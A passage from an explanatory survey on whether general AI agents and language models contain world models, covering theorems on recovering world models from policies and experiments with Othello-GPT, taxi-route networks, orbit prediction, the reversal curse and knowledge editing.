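Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler recovery procedure. They generated random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random movement. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about $\delta$. The average error of the recovered models still fell as agents handled deeper goals, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about the rate the theorem would predict. The theorem's worst-case condition is therefore probably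 stricter than necessary, at least for small worlds.

### When the agent cannot see everything

The theorem requires a fully visible world, so it doesn't cover an ambulance crew, who can't see round corners. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that choose partly at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would be right half the time, and its bets would reveal nothing.

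Cifuentes points out that the result, oddly, holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the trips, and its only informed decision is the opening bet. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing could perform perfectly without any information about the hidden world. The extension shows that success at the original goals requires information about the hidden world, but it doesn't show how an agent could get it.

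Another of Cifuentes's results makes the questions simpler. The original goals allow for every order in which the clear runs could come, and five clear runs in ten trips can come in 252 orders. Each of Cifuentes's questions needs only two alternatives, such as one clear run or three blocked runs in a row. If the chance of a clear run is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three blocked runs to one clear run, because the chance of three blocked runs is $0.7^3$, or about 0.34. But it prefers one clear run to four blocked runs, which have a chance of $0.7^4$, or about 0.24. These two choices alone place the chance of a clear run between 0.28 and 0.32.

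Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, showed why an agent needs memory when some information is hidden. Two mornings may look identical from the ambulance station even if the radio announced an exam on only one of them. If the right bet about the river road clearly differs between the two, an agent whose memory is the same on both mornings must do badly on at least one. To keep its average error low, the agent therefore needs a memory that differs between such mornings. Nayebi assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of tests, which is more realistic than assuming a limit on its failure at every goal.

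Simple bets are not enough to recover an agent's probabilities in this setting, because an agent that puts the chance of a clear run at 0.6 and one that puts it at 0.9 would both bet on it. Nayebi would instead offer the agent a choice between betting on the clear run and entering a lottery with known odds, and then vary the lottery's odds. The odds at which the agent switches to the lottery show roughly what probability its choices reflect.

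An agent that tries actions and observes their results still cannot determine what would have happened had it acted differently. In one city, the river road and the ring road are always blocked on the same days, while in another, exactly one of them is blocked each day. If each road is clear half the time in both cities, a driver who can try only one road a day gets the same results in both and cannot tell which city they are in. After a jam on the river road, the driver therefore cannot know whether the ring road would have been blocked, as in the first city, or clear, as in the second.

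### Agents that cope when the world changes

According to an earlier theorem, a different kind of generality requires a causal model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent with one fixed aim that must keep deciding well as its surroundings change. Their example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has had a new treatment. The doctor is told about the treatment but can't practise on the new patients first. To sort them well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

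The proof again relies on finding the point at which a decision changes. The questioner describes an altered world to the agent, for instance one in which a treatment has cured a certain share of patients, and varies the share until the agent decides differently. With enough such alterations, covering every relevant variable, these switching points determine which variables affect which, and how strongly. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered causal model has only small errors, though it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with a nearly correct causal model can make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

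The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, so it applies to the doctor's assessment of risk but not to the treatment. It also requires the agent to cope with a very large set of changes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the recovery assumes unlimited exact answers from the agent. It lists as an open problem how many experiments would be needed if each revealed only one action.

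An agent that handles new goals in an unchanging world can manage with less causal knowledge. If the queue on the north bridge and the queue outside the school always form at the same moment, a predictive model can give the right probabilities for both without representing which one causes the other. But if someone moves the school's exam, the agent needs that causal knowledge to predict how the queues will change.

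### A model in the policy and a model in use

Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An agent that used a table to look up the best action for every goal and situation, much as Block's conversation machine looks up its replies, would satisfy the theorem. A questioner could recover every probability in the model from the agent's choices, even though the agent would never predict anything.

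Like Block's, this table would be far too large to build, so a real agent must compute most of its answers. The easiest way to do that often involves something like a model. For the bets about the river road, an agent could store the transition probability, 0.3, and compare it with the share of clear runs that each goal requires. This argument from efficiency isn't part of the theorem, though, and a compact set of heuristics might do well enough on the tasks that people set in practice.

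Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free route to general agents, and that this removes a main reason for avoiding explicit models. The first claim is right if it means that a general agent must somehow acquire the information a world model contains. The second is weaker, because the theorem applies equally to an agent built around a world model and to one trained only to choose actions, so it gives no reason to think that the model-based agent would be easier to build. To find out whether a trained network uses a model, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether its choices change accordingly.

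### One model or several

The theorems also require a single complete model only if the agent's goals are very varied. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an optimal policy for just one goal reveals about the environment. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ ways to assign an action to each state. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, each assignment is optimal in an equal share of them, so learning which is optimal provides $n \log_2 m$ bits of information. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the same environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities.

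Even agents with many goals may have patchy models. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an imperfect agent that acts only on the current state can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit for goals of every depth, partly because shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible at one step does only 37 per cent as well as possible at a goal that repeats the step a hundred times. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, and guarantee that the model recovered from the agent is accurate only for the transitions where it passes.

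They illustrated this with an agent in a maze of 625 cells. The agent took a nearly ideal route to fetch a key and open a door when both were in places where its model had passed the test. When it had to fetch a pen and write on paper in places where the model had failed, it often went round in circles. The agent planned with an explicit model built from limited exploration, so the experiment shows how to find the reliable parts of a model, but not that agents without explicit models develop one. The test also requires the examiner to already know the true probabilities or have good estimates of them.

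A partial model can even be an advantage. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that an agent able to carry out a set of instructions must contain a model of the parts of the world those instructions involve. In their tests with a tabletop robot arm, a language model that considered only actions likely to work, such as picking up a block with nothing on top, did better than one that had to predict the outcome of every action.

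The same reasoning applies to the switchboard. If each goal an examiner sets is about only one of four subjects (ambulances, deliveries, exams or contracts), then each specialist must contain a model of its own subject, but nothing requires those models to be connected. Nayebi proves that when tests come in separate blocks like this, memory must preserve the distinctions that matter within each block. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but one shared memory would satisfy the condition as well as four separate ones.

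The requirement changes if the examiner treats the city as one environment. The goals then include being on the school's street with an ambulance on the morning of an exam. An agent with a low failure rate on all such goals must have the probability of Tuesday's jam encoded in its policy. The switchboard would fail at these goals, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. The conclusion that a general agent has a connected model therefore depends mostly on the assumption that it is already competent at goals that cross subjects.

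A task that spans two subjects doesn't always require a model that connects them. If deliveries and exams never affected each other, an agent could use two separate models to find the chance that the bread arrives on time and the chance that the exam starts on time, then multiply them to get the right chance of both. A connected model is useful only where one subject affects what happens in the other. Even then, the effect may be rare. In most cities the exam timetable affects an ambulance on only a few mornings a year, so an agent trained on ordinary days could do almost perfectly without modeling that connection.

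## Tests for world models inside trained networks

The theorems in section 7 don't show whether a capable agent uses the world model that its policy contains. Finding out requires experiments on actual networks. The simplest tool is a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). If a probe can predict from a language model's activations whether the bridge is closed, the information is present, though the model may never use it. In an intervention, researchers change the activations so that they represent a closed bridge as open. If the model then sends the ambulance across, it was using that information. But it might use it only in the tasks it was trained on. To check this, researchers give the model a few examples of a new task and see how it extrapolates, since a system that reasons from a world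 model of the city should use the same world model in the new task.

### A network that learned Othello

Much of this research began with the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of squares, with no information about the rules or the board. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. It hadn't simply memorised games. A copy trained without the quarter of all possible games that open on the square C5 chose an illegal move 0.02 per cent of the time.

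Li and colleagues then trained probes to work out from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, or roughly one square per board. A probe of an untrained network was wrong about 26 per cent. (It did better than guessing because the list of moves contains some information about the board, and even random weights pass part of it on.)

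To find out whether the network used this board, they changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc as the other colour. They compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting an error for each legal move it left out and each illegal one it included. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 it would have averaged if its moves had stayed the same. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network wasn't just recalling similar positions.

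A probe can also miss information that a network contains. Li and colleagues had to use small neural networks as probes, because simpler ones were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the simple probes had failed because they were trained to detect black and white discs. Othello-GPT instead represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Simple probes for "mine" and "yours" were right about 99.6 per cent of squares, and the researchers could flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a list of numbers to the activations at each layer.

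The internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves before it computes the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because few squares are empty and each of those is more likely to be legal. Changing the internal board still changed the moves in these late positions, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a finding by other researchers that Othello-GPT's model of the game is fragmented. Other networks also learn the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found the layout of the board in all of them.

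### Good directions from a bad map

A program can do well at predicting legal moves without any information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a board with seven columns, each a thousand discs high, where players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. To detect that it isn't tracking the board, an examiner has to look far enough ahead for a column to fill up.

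Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. They converted taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions such as "east, north, north", and trained networks to predict the next turn. If two routes bring a taxi to the same corner with the same destination, a network with a coherent map should allow the same onward routes after both. If the routes end at different corners, it should allow, from each corner, the onward routes that are possible only from there. The table shows results for three networks, each trained on a different kind of route. The last two columns are scores from 0 to 1.

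| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the corner | Same place, same continuations | Different places, different continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varying traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

For pairs of places it had not seen together, the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the street maps that best fitted the networks' routes, even the map for the network trained on random wandering had streets pointing in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors can't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

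The bad map mattered when there were detours. The researchers replaced some of each network's turns with other legal turns, as a closed bridge might force a driver to do. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns, only about two thirds of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were valid, and when they replaced 10 per cent, fewer than one in ten were. The network trained on random wandering still produced valid routes at least half the time when they replaced 75 per cent. The network trained on shortest routes isn't a counterexample to the theorem on general agents, because it fails at the varied goals that the theorem requires.

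Othello models showed the same contrast. The Othello-GPT trained on random games passed both of the new tests, while a version trained on championship games failed them and broke down as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. Good players and taxi drivers in a hurry visit only a small part of what is possible, so a model can predict their behaviour well with rules that are useless elsewhere. Random games show less skill, but they describe the game better because they cover more of it.

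Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the arrangement of three people. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it mostly gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 on the test of this consistency.

Training a network to predict several steps ahead instead of one can make such maps more coherent, but it can also add errors. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained this way produced more similar activations for different histories that led to the same future, as a coherent map requires. However, the networks also learned shortcuts that don't exist. In a toy example, the training routes ran from A through C to E and from B through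 D to E, and a model that predicted two steps ahead came to expect a street from A to D. Zhong and colleagues reduced these errors by also training the network to predict its own activations at the later steps, which tied its predictions to the route in between.

### Orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton's laws later explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that don't involve orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws.

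The method, called an inductive bias probe, fine-tunes a trained network on many small invented tasks and tests how it extrapolates from each one. The results show which kinds of pattern the network tends to infer. Despite its name, the probe doesn't examine activations.

One test world is a line of five positions. An agent starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. The network first learns to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The researchers then randomly label each position 0 or 1 and fine-tune the network on 100 lists of moves, each paired with the label of the position where it ends. The fine-tuned network then labels other lists. The researchers do this for 100 random labellings. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a network that extrapolates from the agent's position should give both lists the same label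 each time.

Let $m_D(x)$ be the label that the network gives to input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the state that $x$ leads to. The two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = \Pr\big[m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

R-IB measures how often two inputs that lead to the same state get the same label (respecting state). D-IB measures how often two inputs that lead to different states get different labels (distinguishing state). A network that labelled every input 0 would respect state perfectly but never distinguish it, and random labels would do roughly the reverse, so a network has to do well on both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that a perfect score is 1.

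In a test on orbits, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variance. They then fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the state in Newton's mechanics, which consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They compared it with an "oracle", a simple learner to which they gave the state directly. The network often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for very similar ones.

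They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on a planet. By Newton's law, the force between masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. Given the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. In a larger test on thousands of simulated systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the data, to find what law its predictions followed. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part at all. Another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$.

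The network almost certainly doesn't compute a cosine of a cosine. A formula search always returns a formula, and it will be a strange one when the predictions follow no simple law. The failure is informative because the same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. The network's task was harder than the oracle's, since a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit and so can't be worked out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including the force at two points of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance then changed within an orbit, but the network still failed, as it did when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

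The table gives some of the scores for the line of five positions and for Othello. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. The other two types, LSTM and Mamba-2, read the input one step at a time and keep a running summary.

| Network | Pre-trained on legal moves | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
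| LSTM | yes | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | no | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2 | yes | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | no | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | yes | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

All the pre-trained networks almost always chose legal moves. But even on a line with five positions, the transformer was far from consistent in how it treated the same position. In Othello, pre-training did not change the transformer's score for treating identical boards alike, and it lowered the score for telling different boards apart.

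Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves, so telling them apart does little to help a network that only has to name legal moves. The pre-trained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones. All five types of network the researchers tested showed this gap. When they fine-tuned a network to reproduce whole boards, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one.

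This is compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT, which showed that the network's internal board affects its moves, because a network can use such a board to choose moves without relying on it to learn something else. Pre-training also helped more than the table suggests. The pre-trained transformer had evidently learned something about the board that it could reuse. When the new task was to say which colour had more discs, it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a transformer that started from random weights.

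The researchers also ran a small experiment on three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and a number for ten of those positions. The model had to predict the remaining numbers, which were forces, though the prompt didn't mention that. Most of the predictions across five solar systems were poor.

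A person who thought of Newton's law could do this quickly with a spreadsheet, because the force multiplied by the square of the distance is the same at every point in an orbit. That law surely appeared many times in the models' training text. The models may have made mistakes in hundreds of calculations. They may also have failed to connect what they had learned about gravity with a column of unlabelled numbers, which would be a failure of what Fodor called isotropy.

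### Why the network missed gravity

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame much of the failure on how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. The network started with no information about which bins were next to each other, and Liu and colleagues showed that it had learned this only roughly by the end of training. Without a good measure of distance, it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

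Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. When the network could use the last 100 positions, it learned a good Keplerian model, which describes the orbit as an ellipse. Simple probes of the network's activations recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. When the network could use only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

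This success is weaker than it looks. Newton's laws need only two successive positions to predict the next one, so limiting the network to two gives it part of the answer. Every sun in these simulations had the same mass, so the force depended on position alone. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, so they haven't shown that their network would use gravity in a new task. Still, their results show that the original failure was partly due to the set-up, and they suggest why training a network only to predict orbits doesn't lead it to Newton's laws. The Keplerian network predicted better, because a curve fitted to a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

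### Arithmetic by many small rules

In section 2, a short program that adds digits and carries replaced an enormous table of sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) report that language models do arithmetic in a third way. They studied four models, including two versions of Llama 3, as each answered problems such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step.

Only a small share of the neurons (the network's individual units) mattered for arithmetic. Most of these responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every answer in that range. If a second neuron raises the probability of answers between 140 and 160, and a third does so for answers that end in 8, only 158, the right answer, gets all three increases. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

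They confirmed that the model used these rules by switching off the neurons for one kind of rule. Accuracy on the sums to which that rule applied fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other sums. It didn't fall to zero because several rules apply to each sum. In another model, Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so the rules had not replaced an earlier method.

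A set of rules may be no worse than an algorithm. A number's approximate size and its last digit can determine it exactly, so enough overlapping rules would amount to a correct method. When Llama 3 got a sum wrong, it had plenty of relevant rules, but together they raised the probability of the right answer too little. The models tested read a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes the method taught in schools hard to learn. The result might be different for models that read one digit at a time.

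People use heuristics too. Many would subtract 68 from 226 by taking away 70 and adding 2. But a person can also use the written method when it matters, and can explain why the shortcut works. A language model can use the written method too if it writes out its working, but experiments on single-step answers don't test this. Finding heuristics inside a network therefore doesn't show that the whole system lacks a general method, although it does show that a correct answer is poor evidence of one.

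### The same picture from two networks

Ordinary training may generally lead networks to learn separate rules for the same thing. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if a network has several disconnected versions of what should be one concept, such as one way to add for physics and another for calculus. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background.

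Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and outputting its colour. Each neuron's activity across all the points also forms a picture, which shows how the network builds up the final image. One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained another network by the usual method to draw the same skull. The two outputs were identical, but the bred network was built largely from parts that each controlled one feature, while in the trained network the features were tangled together. Small changes to the bred network's weights tended to vary the skull in meaningful ways, and similar changes to the trained network did so much less.

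No test of the finished pictures could have distinguished the two networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that two networks can agree on everything observed and differ as soon as someone intervenes. A language model fractured in this way would be a switchboard inside a single network, with one version of the bridge for questions about deliveries and another for questions about contracts. Kumar and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate, and a network that draws a skull is very different from a language model. The bred network also came from an unusual process with no fixed target, so we can't infer from the comparison how common tangles are in networks trained on varied material.

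### Larger and newer models

Most of the networks in these experiments were small and learned only one thing. A language model might form better world models than they did, because it learns about streets from novels, news reports and directions, and varied training data made the taxi and Othello networks more coherent. It could also form worse ones, because it has only patchy descriptions of a complicated world, whereas the small networks had millions of error-free examples of a simple one.

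Tests on large models have given mixed results. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (June 2026) reports that leading models are unreliable at predicting what an action will do in a text-based game, especially when the game changes by itself or the answer requires arithmetic. Models fine-tuned for such predictions did much better. In tests with physical settings, leading models were close to chance at predicting the result of several steps, while people were highly accurate. Some of the survey's evidence dates from 2024 and covers models that better ones have since replaced.

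In October, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven language models gave probabilities that fit together, which would be a different sign of a single world model. Suppose a model puts the chance of an exam tomorrow at 0.2, the chance of a jam if there is an exam at 0.9, and the chance of a jam otherwise at 0.1. Its overall chance of a jam should then be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26. Potash asked for such probabilities about invented situations, with the relevant records in the prompt. The most coherent models were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whose errors were equivalent to about two and three percentage points, respectively, for an event with an even chance. Neither had been trained specifically for this. Longer reasoning didn't explain the differences, because these two models used 400 to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, while three less coherent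 ones used 4,400 or more.

That is much better than GPT-4's performance on the seating puzzles, though the tests are too different to compare directly. Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, so Potash measured accuracy separately. The prompt also contained all the relevant records, so the models did not have to find them among everything else they had learned.

### World models written as programs

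A language model can also write down its world model, as Astra did with the rules of unfamiliar games. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well five models do this from a description alone. In one part of the study, each model made three attempts at turning each of nine simple games into a formal model that lists the players, the possible states, the actions and the probability of each result. Of the 135 world models produced, all but one passed a strict check for completeness and consistency, but only 28 matched the structure of the researchers' own version.

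| Model | Exact matches out of 27 | Average agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.17 |

This ranking does not show how well the models understood the games, because a game can be formalised correctly in several ways, and splitting one state into two lowers the score even if the game is unchanged. Claude Opus 5 came last mainly because it added detail. The researchers found that agreement depended more on the game than on the language model, as we would expect if some games have several reasonable formalisations.

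But some of the added detail was wrong. One game allowed two levels of bid, and its description ruled out inventing others. Opus 5 produced a version with four levels and 101 states. That version would run without errors, but a program that used it to plan would find good strategies for the four-level game instead of the original.

Djaffal and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and scored their first attempts. The models also had only the description to work from and no game to play, whereas Astra could make a move, see that a rule in its notes was wrong and correct it.

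## Whether language models share knowledge across tasks

A language model learns most of its facts from separate documents. If it combines them into a global model, changing one fact should change every answer that depends on it, as changing the state of the bridge did in the city model. Researchers test this by giving a language model a new fact, through training, the prompt or an edit to its weights, and then asking about something that follows from it.

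### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether a model that learns "A is B" can infer "B is A", which is about the simplest consequence a fact can have. They invented facts about imaginary people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The name always came first in one group of 30 facts, and the description always came first in another. Each fact came in 30 wordings. The facts in a third group appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

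| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Berglund and colleagues trained models on sentences that put a name before a description. When given the description and asked for the name, the models assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Trying other models, larger models and over ten times as much data didn't help. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text, and its developers may have trained it to avoid identifying people.

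A likely cause is that these models learn by predicting the next word. Training on the sentence about Barrington makes the model more likely to produce the film after her name, but gives it no practice at producing her name after the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal test where Llama scored zero, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

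*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that more text alone won't solve the problem. Most facts are rare, so many appear in only one order even in trillions of words. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions. The curse is therefore not a limit on neural networks in general. But training on both orders teaches the network the second answer separately, whereas a network with a global model would infer it from the first.

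### Edits that do not spread

Knowledge editing changes a few of a trained network's weights to replace one fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the facts that follow from it change too. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince an extra brother, the brother's siblings should now include Prince. The model should give new answers about the professions of Prince's siblings, and about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. The edit should also hold under his full name, Prince Roger Nelson. Tyka Nelson should still be his sister, and his mother should not change.

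Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on models with up to 20 billion weights. Average scores were between 38 and 66 per cent, even though the researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Edits nearly always held when a question used another name for the same person, but in GPT-2 the methods scored only 14 to 39 per cent on questions that combined the edit with another fact. When models failed, their output was usually an unrelated answer or a statement that the answer was unknown, rather than the old answer.

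A much simpler method did best, which was to leave the weights unchanged and begin the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This beat editing by 29 points in LLaMA, and GPT-3 scored between 78 and 90 per cent on the three sets of facts.

The editing methods may be partly responsible for these failures. Changing the word "open" to "closed" on one of the city model's screens, without changing the record of the bridge, would not change any of the routes, however well connected the model was. One of the methods also worked better in larger networks. But nobody has yet found a reliable equivalent of the bridge's record in a language model, and researchers were still working on ripple effects in June 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) appeared.

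### Why facts in the prompt behave differently

The reversal curse also disappears when the fact is in the prompt. A transformer's attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. If the prompt says that Barrington directed the film, a model asked about the film can attend to its title and pick up the name beside it, whether the name comes before or after the title.

A model can't search its weights for a fact the way it can search the text of a prompt. It has to recall the fact from the words of the question, and training may have linked the fact to only some of the words that should trigger it. Putting facts in the prompt solves part of what section 6 called the frame problem, because the writer has already picked out the relevant ones. If nobody puts the exam dates in the ambulance dispatcher's prompt, the model has to recall them without a reminder.

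### Facts that no document stated

Prompts don't always work better than training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents giving the distances between well-known cities and places identified only by labels, such as "City 50337". For example, one document might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. City 50337 was Paris, but this fact wasn't in any of the documents, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris.

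After about 5,000 such documents for each of five unknown places, the models named the city 56 per cent of the time without writing out any reasoning. When choosing the city's typical food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57 per cent. They had combined thousands of measurements to identify the city, then used what they already knew about it.

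In other tests, the models learned simple functions from pairs of numbers. After training on many pairs, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6, a model could often write the rule (divide by three and round down) and work backwards from outputs to inputs. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt and didn't let it reason in writing.

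This success seems to conflict with the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models succeeded because the functions were simple and the models already knew how to invert functions. The result with cities may have a similar explanation. A network that already contains a lot of geography can predict thousands of distances by treating "City 50337" as another name for Paris, which is easier than storing each distance. The fact about Barrington's film is arbitrary and concerns an imaginary person, so existing knowledge doesn't make it easier to store.

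The ability was unreliable. Models combined two learned functions only 6 percentage points more often than a baseline, and did poorly in absolute terms when the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a similar later finding that models could describe behaviour they had learned from examples.

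### Concepts shared across questions and languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for shared knowledge inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million features, many of which each respond to a single recognisable concept. They used the copy to form hypotheses about how the model reached an answer, then tested these by changing activations in the real network.

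Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a question about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento", so Haiku had joined two facts through a representation of the state. It also used a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin, so a correct answer alone wouldn't have shown that it took both steps.

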